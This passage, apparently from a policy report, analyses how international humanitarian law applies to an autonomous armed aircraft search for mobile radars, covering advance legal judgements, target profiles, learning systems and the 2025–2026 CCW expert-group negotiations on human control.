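Two civilian experiments come closer to that situation. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with help from a language model that could advise them, comment on their ideas or act for them. They preferred the adviser, but made the largest gains on average when the model acted for them. The other players gained as well, including those who did not use the help offered. This supports delegation where the machine is better at the task, and suggests that people can lose out by preferring to keep control. But a bargaining game has a clear score, and the model was already superhuman when playing against copies of itself. A commander facing a new enemy in a new area has no comparable assurance of how well a system will perform.

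In the other experiment, MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must interpret their partners' hints. Participants played with an AI that had learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and with a simpler program that followed human-written rules, without knowing which was which. They scored no higher with the learned AI, and they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team did well. The study dates from 2021, and the AI it tested could not explain itself in words, as today's models can. It is still one of the few results that directly concern predictability, and it favours explicit rules.

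Armed forces could test how well commanders predict an autonomous system's behaviour before relying on those predictions. In the simulations Devitt proposes for writing a directive, a commander could watch the first half of each scenario and predict what the aircraft will do in the second. A commander who gets 20 out of 20 right might still be wrong in as many as 14 per cent of similar situations, at a 95 per cent confidence level. To bring that figure below 1 per cent, the commander would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, and would have to start again after any software update that changed how the aircraft behave.

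## Which legal judgements can be made before activation

A commander who can foresee what the armed aircraft will do must still decide whether those actions would be lawful. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, that decision belongs to people. But much of it depends on the circumstances at the time of a strike, and for any strike after the link fails, the commander has to decide before those circumstances exist. Commanding by intent and setting explicit tasks both depend on people being able to make most of the legal judgements before activation. Supporters of human control over each use of force think the most important judgements can only be made at the time of the strike.

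### What the law asks of an attacker

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but its military manual contains similar rules.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. To count as a military objective, an object must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Under the protocol, attackers must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a lorry, is civilian if there is doubt. The commander of the radar search must therefore know what kinds of object the aircraft could attack, and whether those objects will still be military objectives 40 minutes later.

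The same principle forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Even with an ordinary weapon, the commander has to make this judgement in advance, because it is a forecast. But both the harm and the advantage depend on the place and the moment. The commander must estimate who will be near each radar, what indirect harm might follow, such as from a damaged power line, and how much destroying that radar would help. The answer can change if a bus stops beside the radar or headquarters cancels the evening crossing.

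*Precautions* require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is the hardest to perform in advance because it depends on new information.

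*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop where 27 legal experts discussed how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. Participants thought users should know at least six things: what the weapon could attack, what affects whether and when it attacks, what in its surroundings could change how it works, how and when they can intervene, what affects whether the attack is lawful, and how the weapon might fail or misidentify a target.

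None of the rules requires certainty, and IHL sets no maximum failure rate. Commanders must judge in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. If an aircraft destroys a civilian lorry because of an unforeseen malfunction, the commander may not have broken the law if everyone involved took sufficient care. A commander who knew that lorries could trigger the weapon would be in a much weaker legal position.

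### When the attack begins

Many of these rules apply to "attacks". Additional Protocol I defines these as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but does not specify when an attack begins. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but the eight aircraft may use force more than half an hour after a person last made a decision. If the attack begins at activation, the commander must have made every judgement by then. If it begins when an aircraft engages a vehicle, the law seems to require judgements when nobody is in contact with the aircraft.

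*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) from the research institute SIPRI, describes two ways of settling the question. The first is to ask when someone or something comes into direct danger. That could be when an aircraft selects a vehicle, when it identifies the vehicle as a possible target, or at activation, since everything in the area is then at risk.

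The second is to look for the human act that sets off the attack, and the law on mines offers a precedent. The 1996 Amended Protocol II belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. It repeats part of the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but replaces "attacks" with "use" and defines indiscriminate use as a kind of placement. Soldiers must therefore satisfy the rule when they lay a mine, even if it explodes months later. For an autonomous weapon, the act most like laying a mine is activation.

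The analogy is imperfect because a mine is dangerous where soldiers lay it, whereas aircraft leaving their base do not yet threaten anyone in the search area. Boulanin and colleagues suggest a possible exception for weapons that begin searching only when they arrive. In the radar search, the link should last until shortly after arrival, so the operator could keep the weapons locked until the aircraft reach the edge of the area. The commander could then check the latest photographs and confirm that the crossing will go ahead before the operator unlocks the weapons.

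The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that an attack starts at activation, which it defines as the point when the system no longer needs a person to select and engage targets. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and since updated, counts each engagement of a specific target as an attack. The four permitted engagements would therefore be four attacks that all begin at the same time. The ICRC reasons that only people can make the legal assessments, and that nobody takes part after activation. Someone who thinks machines may carry out part of the assessment need not accept that an attack starts at activation.

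The U.S. government disagrees. Its *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) states that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

How to count attacks is also disputed. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* describes a case in which a commander has launched 13 attacks if lawyers count shots and eight if they count targets. The case illustrates the argument of Kwik's *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, which rejects both "each shot" and "each activation" as definitions of an attack and groups strikes by how close together they are in time and space.

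If the whole radar search is one attack, the value of destroying four radars could justify harm to civilians beside one of them, but if each engagement is a separate attack, each has to justify its own harm. The ICRC allows a compromise in a very similar case, where a force sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The force may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack, provided that the whole attack has definite limits. The commander could therefore count a radar's threat to the evening crossing towards the value of striking it, but would still have to weigh the civilian harm from each strike.

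### The test of every possible strike

The ICRC holds that the attacks begin when the weapon is activated, and that users must therefore ensure by then that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. This applies to anything that might trigger a strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Users must also allow for every relevant change they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this feasible only under strict constraints, because every additional road, hour or type of target adds possibilities to assess.

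The test must be limited to foreseeable changes, because any sensor can fail and no weapon could otherwise pass, but it is still demanding. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle if its users can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. In the earlier example, the chance of mistaking at least one civilian vehicle for a radar was 63 per cent, or 22 per cent under tighter bounds. A commander who knew either figure could hardly call a strike on a civilian vehicle unforeseeable. The ICRC gives no percentage below which the risk becomes acceptable, and experts disagree on how much uncertainty the law permits.

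Averages can hide unlawful strikes. Suppose the aircraft identify radars perfectly. In 95 per cent of the places where a radar might park, nobody is close enough to be hurt, while in the other 5 per cent a strike would endanger ten civilians, perhaps at a petrol station. On average, four engagements would endanger two civilians in total. A commander might accept that figure in return for four radars. But the chance that at least one strike happens beside ten people is

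1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19 per cent,

and the commander might consider that strike excessive. Under the ICRC's test, the commander has to exclude those places or not activate the weapons. Excluding them gives up only about one radar in 20, if the commander knows where they are.

A judgement about civilians also goes out of date. Boulanin and colleagues find that states mostly want it to be closer to the use of force if the surroundings change quickly or civilians are likely to be present. A 2019 summary of the talks held by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) likewise records a view that human judgement must be close in time to the attack to be meaningful. Suppose the commander limits attacks to a part of the area without roads or houses, where civilians turn up at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that some arrive within t hours is

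1 − e^(−t/2).

If photographs taken at activation show nobody there, the chance that civilians arrive during the 40-minute flight is 28 per cent. For a ten-minute flight, it is 8 per cent. If the photographs are already two hours old at activation, the chance that civilians have arrived by the end of the 40-minute flight is 74 per cent. Shortening the flight therefore does little to reduce the risk if the commander relies on old information.

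Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that a commander can complete the duty to verify targets at activation, however tight the bounds are. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, determining the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. In the radar search, people can do much of this beforehand for mobile radars as a class, but nobody can single out a particular vehicle until an aircraft finds it. Because the duty applies to the actual target, Sari concludes that it continues after activation. The proportionality judgement must then also wait, since it applies only to attacks on military objectives.

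If Sari is right, the aircraft could attack without a link only if the law lets a machine perform the last part of verification. The ICRC holds that people may use machines for technical tasks but may not delegate the legal determination. The question is therefore whether matching a vehicle to a profile that people have already assessed is a technical task or part of the legal determination.

### Target profiles

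Which legal judgements can be made before activation depends partly on how well the target profile represents the target. In a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes, the campaign group Article 36 describes a target profile as only an approximation of what people intend. Designers may intend an anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but if its profile is any weight above 10 kilograms, civilians, animals and vehicles will also set it off.

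The commander must know everything that fits the profile, including things nobody wants to attack. Suppose a crude profile covers any large vehicle with a hot engine, and the area contains four radars and 36 lorries that fit. If the aircraft are equally likely to find any of them first, the first strike has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a radar. A profile that also requires a radar signal should exclude most or all of the lorries, but the aircraft would miss radars that are switched off.

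Testing can conceal this problem. If engineers test the heat profile only on armoured vehicles, they may tell the commander that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles, even though they don't know what else triggers it. If the profile comes from machine learning, people may not be able to identify the features that trigger the weapon, and the things it mistakes for targets may not look like targets to a person.

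Designers could also give the aircraft profiles of things to spare, such as ambulances. Article 36 objects that this reverses the presumption of civilian status, because the law protects an object unless there is evidence that it is military, while the aircraft would protect only what they recognised as civilian. This is a good argument against relying on such profiles alone, but they can still prevent some mistakes. Similarly, most of the experts whom Bruun and colleagues consulted accepted programming a weapon to hold fire when in doubt as an additional safeguard, but not as a replacement for human judgement.

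### Targets that keep their status and targets that lose it

Even a perfect target profile would leave a legal problem if the target's status could change. Some objects are military by *nature*, including tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. A hill, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross, or a hotel where they are staying becomes a military objective only because of its location, purpose or use.

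An air-defence radar will almost certainly still be a military objective at the end of the 40 minutes. A civilian lorry that the enemy is using to carry soldiers is a military objective only during that use. If the soldiers get out and a family gets in, the lorry looks the same to the sensors, but attacking it is now unlawful. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Such objects are also usually easier to distinguish from civilian ones. For instance, a submarine's acoustic signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's.

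Most experts at the workshop agreed that objects that are military by nature raise fewer problems as targets, but not all favoured banning all other targets. One argued that the decision should depend on whether sensors can detect the features that make something a target. Boulanin and colleagues note that some states presume that anyone or anything in a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. Such a presumption would make advance judgement much easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the presumption of civilian status unless the commander has good evidence that civilians have left.

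Even a radar can stop being a military objective during the flight, for example if friendly troops capture it and it no longer helps the enemy. Destroying it must also still offer a military advantage at the time of the strike, though an enemy radar will usually be worth destroying even if headquarters cancels the crossing.

A person's legal status can change within seconds. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target, but only while doing so. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. The thief is a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain. A sensor would detect the same movements in both cases.

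Soldiers gain legal protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) stresses that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the law does not protect their targets. Attackers also may not deny quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Surrender is difficult to recognise because there is no single agreed signal. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. Sensors may also produce similar readings for a soldier laying down a rifle and one preparing to fire.

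The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of violations. It adds that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury may amount to denying quarter. It therefore seeks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Bruun and colleagues report that some states and experts see the inability to recognise surrender or injury as a limitation of current technology, since machines may come to recognise both as well as people do or better.

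The proposed ban would not cover the armed search because the aircraft target radars, even though a surrendering crew would still be at risk. Aiming weapons at objects rather than people therefore makes the legal judgement about the target less likely to change, but not the judgement about people nearby.

### The armed search, judgement by judgement

The commander has to settle at least seven things before activating the armed aircraft. The table shows the legal judgement each one supports, how events could undo that judgement, and what could still limit the damage after the link fails.

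| What the commander settles | Judgement it supports | Change that would undo it | What could still help without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type: mobile air-defence radars | Whatever matches the profile is a military objective | A civilian vehicle matches the profile, or friendly troops capture a radar | A second, independent sensor check |
| Area | The commander knows which civilian places could be at risk | Displaced families set up camp, or an aircraft loses its position | Excluded zones, and a return to base if position is uncertain |
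| Duration: 40 minutes | Few relevant changes can happen | A ceasefire begins, or traffic increases early | A clock that stops all engagements |
| Number of engagements: four | Total harm has a ceiling, and each strike is still worthwhile | The first two strikes remove the threat, so later ones achieve less | A lower cap |
| Expected civilian presence | Strikes will endanger few civilians or none | A line of cars enters the area | Holding fire when sensors detect people or cars |
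| Acceptable incidental harm | Expected harm is not excessive compared with the advantage | Headquarters cancels the crossing, or more people are near a radar than expected | A stricter limit on strikes near civilians |
| Means of cancelling | Someone can stop an attack that has become unlawful | Jamming starts earlier than expected | An order to stop engaging when the link fails |

The judgement about target type is the most likely to remain valid, provided that the target profile is accurate. The judgements about civilian presence and incidental harm are the most likely to become outdated, and the aircraft can correct them only by detecting what has changed. Once the link fails, the commander cannot cancel the attack, so the duty to cancel becomes a duty to have chosen, before activation, good conditions for the aircraft to stop.

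The ICRC does not think advance instructions are enough on their own. It also rejects the argument that intervention was not feasible merely because the chosen weapon did not allow it. If another weapon or method was practicable and would have let a person intervene, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it. In the example, the commander could send the unarmed aircraft in the afternoon and, after they land, have a person approve strikes on the radars they found. This may not work as well, because the radars might move again in the meantime. But to rule this option out, the commander would need to show that it was not a practicable way of reducing civilian harm.

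If intervention is impossible, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a reliable way of disabling or destroying itself. It also wants to limit use to situations without civilians. The armed search already limits target type, area, duration and number of engagements, but it fails this last condition as long as it includes roads with civilian traffic. The commander could meet the condition by searching a wide area but allowing engagements only in a small part of it, as described earlier, provided that good, recent evidence showed no civilians in that part.

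### The case that existing law is enough

The U.S. government and some legal scholars don't share the interpretation of the law behind the ICRC's test. Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two ideas of what IHL is for. Some believe it regulates effects and lets armed forces use any combination of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. Others believe it also requires people to make certain judgements themselves.

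In a 2017 paper available from the Department of Defense, the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. To explain how this would work, the 2019 paper states that the law imposes duties on combatants, never on machines. Commanders have always had to act on imperfect information, and the law requires a good-faith assessment of what they know at the time. The United States then distinguishes three uses of autonomy. A weapon may home in on a target that the operator has already chosen, supply information that helps a person choose, or select targets that the commander did not know about at activation, as the armed aircraft would.

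The United States considers even this last use potentially lawful, and compares it to placing anti-tank mines in a mountain pass without knowing which tank will set them off. Under this reasoning, the commander satisfies distinction by intending to attack potential military objectives with a weapon that selects them reliably enough. To satisfy proportionality, the commander must judge that activating the weapon would not pose an excessive risk to civilians compared with the expected advantage. The commander must also take precautions, which may include warnings, monitoring and self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms.

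People judge before activation whether a class of targets are military objectives, and the machine then finds members of that class. The machine therefore need not understand the law. According to the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), nobody has to program it to assess whether a target is a military objective.

A commander can make an advance judgement of proportionality more robust by leaving a margin for unexpected civilian harm. Suppose the commander expects no civilians near the radars but finds that each strike would still be proportionate if a few were there. The judgement then still holds if that many people arrive. A margin works best for valuable targets, because a minor target may not justify any additional harm. It does not help with distinction, because allowing for more harm cannot make a civilian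 lorry a military objective.

The United States suggests that using an autonomous weapon might itself be a precaution the commander should take, if the weapon would attack enemy forces entering an area more selectively than a minefield or artillery fire. Software could also record each use for investigators, flag unusual uses and improve through updates. Russia has argued that such weapons reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

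*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) goes further than the U.S. papers. Jensen argues that the protocol's rules on precautions require an analysis, but not that a human perform it. Future machines may do it as well as people or better. Jensen points out that states have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets, and cites Masahiro Kurosaki's view that the law's focus on people is a product of history. Jensen also cites Britain's complaint that nobody has produced clear evidence that existing regulation is inadequate.

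The protocol's wording is a problem for Jensen because it addresses the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and almost everyone accepts that this means people. Jensen's defenders can reply that people may fulfil a duty by relying on a good tool, such as a radar that locates enemy artillery. Germany takes an intermediate position. Bruun and colleagues report that it does not require physical control at all times, provided that users have sufficient assurance that the weapon will act foreseeably and within the law, the rules of engagement and their own intentions.

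The U.S. argument is strongest on timing, because mines and other delayed weapons show that the law accepts some judgements made well before the harm. But its main examples involve incoming projectiles and a mountain pass where the commander expects tanks, so there is relatively little doubt about what will trigger the weapon. These examples support the case for an armed search in empty country better than for one over busy roads.

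The history of mines also supports the ICRC's position. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them. Amended Protocol II later required fencing and monitoring and limited how long landmines remain active, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines. States evidently did not think the general rules gave enough protection. This weakens the claim that general rules are always enough, though it does not prove that autonomous weapons need the same treatment as mines, since a radar profile can be far more selective than a pressure plate.

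### Weapons reviews and systems that learn

States make one legal judgement long before any mission, when they review a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon in some or all circumstances. Many other states conduct the same reviews as good practice.

Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use. They consider its explosive or other payload, how it reaches the target and what its users intend to do with it. If people cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, it is indiscriminate by nature and nobody may use it. A review can also set limits, such as allowing forces to use the aircraft only against certain radars in areas without similar civilian vehicles.

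The commander still has to judge each attack, because a weapon that is lawful in the desert may be unlawful in a town. The United States warns that problems may arise if forces use a weapon in ways its designers and testers did not consider. If the reviewers approved the aircraft for attacking a radar that the operator had already selected, their approval would be little evidence of whether the aircraft can search for radars on its own.

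Both the review and the commander's judgement are less reliable when a system learns after activation, because the system may change the target profile they were based on. For example, an aircraft might adjust its profile during the flight because dust is obscuring the radars. It may then find more radars, but it may also start to include crane lorries, which the reviewed profile excluded.

The ICRC considers weapons that keep learning in this way likely to be indiscriminate by nature if users cannot understand, predict and explain their effects. It also says a new review is needed whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, and nobody can carry out such a review during a 40-minute flight. The organisation Article 36 argues that a state would undermine the purpose of reviews if it skipped a new one because its reviewers had already approved the weapon's ability to change,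 since what counts as a target is central to any legal assessment of a weapon.

Some experts at the workshop thought that learning could make a weapon more reliable if people had tested and reviewed its ability to learn beforehand. That is plausible for learning within narrow limits, such as adjusting a camera to poor light, where testers can explore most of what might change. It is much less convincing for learning a target profile, because the review would have to cover every profile the weapon might develop. Armed forces can get much of the benefit by having aircraft record data in flight, which engineers use afterwards to improve the software. Reviewers can then examine the new version before the next activation.

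## Which limits states have agreed and which they dispute

Governments have negotiated over most of the limits in the armed radar search, including its area, duration and cap on engagements. They negotiate mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and the group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. An agreed text therefore contains only what the most reluctant governments will accept, and may omit limits that most others want.

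### From principles to measures

The convention's members took up the subject in 2013 by asking for an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. None of these limits where or for how long a weapon may operate, or what it may target.

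In its 2023 report, the group was more specific and said that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). India later pointed out that this was the first time the group had listed measures, and that it had asked states to take them only "where necessary".

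The members then asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a draft that he kept revising. The December 2025 version includes five measures for keeping lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under human judgement and control (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The UN's disarmament office lists two later drafts of the full report, from 7 July and 3 September 2026, before the final one (UNODA, 2026).

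The group adopted the report at the end of its last session. On Friday 4 September the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore officially dated 4 September, although the talks ended early on 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

In den Bosch summarised the adopted report for the convention's members the following week. The report characterises autonomous weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, contains prohibitions, and requires control and human judgment, with measures to implement that requirement. It also covers risk reduction and accountability. The drafts and debates of the final week show what states wanted from each measure, but the adopted wording differs from the drafts because the group was still revising the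 text on the last evening.

### A chosen group or a class of targets

States first had to agree on which weapons they were discussing. The December draft described them as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if an operator had set the parameters of its targets.

By the final session, paragraph 25 of the draft also excluded any system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Whether this exception covers the eight aircraft depends on what counts as a group.

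According to automatic United Nations (2026) transcripts, which are not official records, Ireland warned on 31 August of a loophole, because an operator's earlier assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a system operates. In the same transcripts, Bangladesh feared that the phrase "specific group of targets" could let a system pick individuals from a broad category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would make clear that people had chosen every member.

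Norway offered a narrow reading the next day. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time, even if nobody has singled out each one. Three enemy fighters in different parts of a battlefield would not be a specific group, because they are not together.

Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record an understanding of "specific group", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. On this understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. The exception does not apply if they give the system a category or class and the system determines which objects within it to engage. The chair added that a system's characterisation depends on what it can do, not the purpose it was designed for.

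If reconnaissance finds four radars parked around a farm and the commander sends the armed aircraft against those four, the chair's exception would cover the attack. If the commander instead sends the aircraft against any mobile air-defence radar in the area, they count as autonomous weapons, however small the area or short the flight. The same aircraft could therefore be autonomous weapons in one attack but not in another, which is hard to reconcile with a test based on capability.

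The chair's statement also does not specify when a group no longer counts as one. Brazil argued that the exception should not apply when operators choose a target but know nothing about the circumstances of the attack, and wanted them to determine those circumstances too. Singapore replied that people can only anticipate circumstances, not determine them in advance. Israel considered the critical judgement complete once people had chosen the target. China objected to requiring operators to know the moment of engagement, because weapons that a target sets off have existed since the First World War and need not be autonomous.

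This disagreement affects whether the drones count as autonomous weapons in the earlier case, where the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. They probably would on Norway's reading, because the scattered tanks would no longer be a specific group, but probably not on Israel's.

### What happened to each measure

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the drafting in the final week before adoption.

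| Measure | December 2025 draft | Final week of drafting | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target types, duration and area | Limit all three | Still included | Russia wanted to say only that states "can" limit them |
| Number of engagements | Limit it | The chair proposed deleting it and relying on "scale of the operation" | At least seven states supported the deletion; Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and Mexico opposed it |
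| Changes to mission parameters | The system may not change them significantly without human intervention | A person must make or authorise any "material" change | Türkiye wanted room for systems that have lost contact |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Still included | India and the United States doubted that it is always possible or necessary |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | Require both | Already gone | Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss, and the ICRC wanted a limit to military objectives by nature |

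The chair said on 1 September that states disagreed on whether a limit on the number of engagements was needed alongside a limit on scale. Germany and South Korea said the limit on scale already covered it. Czechia pointed out that a defensive system may have to engage many incoming threats very quickly. Türkiye said that fixing the number in advance is impractical when several platforms operate in coordination. Italy thought a limit would be ineffective and might lead to more weapons, presumably because forces could buy extra systems to make up for a low cap on each.

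Egypt replied that the cap was one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Ireland saw it as one of the few concrete limits on how long one human judgement can be used in place of new ones.

The Czech objection is persuasive for missile defence but much weaker for a search over roads with civilian traffic, where a cap limits the damage if the software is faulty. Türkiye's objection is partly right, but a commander can divide the cap among the aircraft beforehand. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that the revised paragraph on measures was essentially in line with the 2023 report, which suggests that an explicit cap had not been restored by then. A commander can still set a cap, and a government can still treat it as part of "scale".

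The December draft's rule against unapproved changes to mission parameters expressly covered changes made through real-time machine learning. A later version applied the rule only while a weapon was active in an operational context. The chair removed that qualifier, reasoning that unapproved changes would be undesirable at any time, and Germany agreed. Türkiye wanted the qualifier restored, arguing that systems must be able to defend themselves, navigate and complete their missions when an enemy jams their communications. As an alternative, it suggested that a person could authorise the later use of a modified system instead of each modification.

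States also disagreed about how large a change should trigger the rule. India asked how a substantial modification differs from any other. New Zealand proposed "materially" so that the rule would cover small changes with real effects. The chair took up "material" on 3 September, saying that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, though commanders would still have to judge what is material.

On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that, in its reading, the rule does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, including for self-protection and navigation. In the radar search, the aircraft could then swap sectors, fly around a storm, or follow a directive that widens the search area under conditions the commander has approved. If dust hid the radars, they could not respond by adding crane lorries to their target profile. This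 interpretation is reasonable for a rule based on human authorisation, but it makes the rule only as strict as the parameters. A government that authorised "any military vehicle in the province" could comply while leaving almost everything to the machine.

**Deactivation.** India argued that timely deactivation depends on a weapon's design and is not always possible. It wanted looser wording that would also allow people to redirect a weapon to another target. The United States doubted that deactivation, or the rule on parameters, would always be necessary to comply with IHL. Spain and Italy supported keeping the measure, and Russia accepted it. The December draft offered mechanisms such as self-deactivation as an alternative to deactivation by a person, and only such mechanisms can work on aircraft that have lost their link.

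**Perimeter and military objects.** Under the December draft, states should confine a weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects, to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. This measure was removed before the final session. In the morning debate of 1 September, only the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots mentioned its removal. Losing the restriction to military objects mattered more than losing the perimeter, because the remaining limit on geographical scope covered much of the same ground.

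The ICRC asked for stronger restrictions in its working paper for the August session. It recommended adding the two rules already described, which would limit targets to objectives that are military by nature and ban weapons designed or used to target people directly (summarised in ICRC, 2026). In the same paper, it asked states to keep the existing prohibitions, especially the one on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. As an observer, the ICRC can propose text but cannot vote or block consensus.

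The chair removed one other provision in the final week, on 3 September. In the December draft, it would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with an exception for training and countermeasures. Some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

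### Whether a judgement before activation is enough

States disagreed most sharply about what people must still be able to do once a weapon is operating. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States objected that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and said that automated control measures had carried out human judgement for decades. The chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modifies "control".

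South Korea welcomed the change. Portugal feared that it could suggest control without a human in the loop. Egypt feared that a weapon might be considered acceptable on the basis of its technical controls alone, with human judgement as an afterthought. Austria found the new order illogical because a person has to judge a situation before deciding what control it needs.

The chair also proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the anticipated effects of an attack that it will comply with IHL. This would allow a commander to control the eight aircraft through bounds set before activation. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It accepted that this need not mean constant direct control, but it wanted to prevent one decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely.

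The armed aircraft would struggle to meet the Irish standard once their link fails, unless the commander's preset stopping conditions count as giving effect to that judgement. Germany liked most of the proposal but wanted to delete "throughout the operation" because it might imply constant oversight. Austria would not accept any wording that made a single advance authorisation sufficient.

Czechia made the fullest case for the opposite view. It argued that people can exercise judgement by defining a weapon's purpose, target profile, area, time limits and conditions for activation and termination, so they need not judge each engagement just before it happens. But it also insisted that people must make the legal assessment themselves and may not transfer it to another autonomous system. This position is close to the case for giving systems explicit tasks within fixed bounds.

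The United States and Russia thought that even the chair's version was too demanding. The United States agreed that commanders must make certain judgements in good faith, but said that existing law does not require them to determine specifically that an attack will comply with it, and that doing so is not always possible in practice. Russia asked who would decide afterwards whether a commander had forecast the effects correctly, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. Russia's question is a fair one for any rule based on foresight, but the law on proportionality already requires commanders to weigh expected harm, so the objection would apply to much more than autonomous weapons.

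According to In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations transcript of the following week's meeting, the adopted report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Both phrases suited the United States, which had welcomed the reversed order that put control before human judgment and had proposed very similar words to replace a broader reference to international law. Supporters of human control still got a requirement for control and a description of how people exercise it. Before joining the consensus, however, Türkiye said that such references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

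States also disagreed about whether they must take all the listed measures. Ireland and Egypt wanted them to be mandatory, and Ireland warned that a merely illustrative list would do little more than restate IHL. India, South Korea, Türkiye, Czechia and Russia regarded the measures as examples, and France said that not all of them are always necessary. The United States preferred a longer list to choose from, because states have different legal obligations. If governments do choose from the list, one could limit a weapon's area of operation but not its duration, another could do the reverse, and both could say they had followed the text.

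### Why some states want binding rules and others do not

Support for negotiations had grown during the year, and by August more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Their main reason is that general rules leave too much open when the technology changes. Ireland argued that the convention exists because new weapons require states to work out what those rules mean in practice. Austria wants legal clarity so that governments do not interpret the law differently. Supporters also see gaps in accountability, because IHL places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, as In den Bosch explained in a March report by ThePrint.

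Bangladesh argued for limits on security grounds. In its view, states restrict weapons when limits make them safer than the weapons do, and delay lets technology overtake existing agreements. This argument does not depend on goodwill, but it may not persuade a government that expects to lead in the technology.

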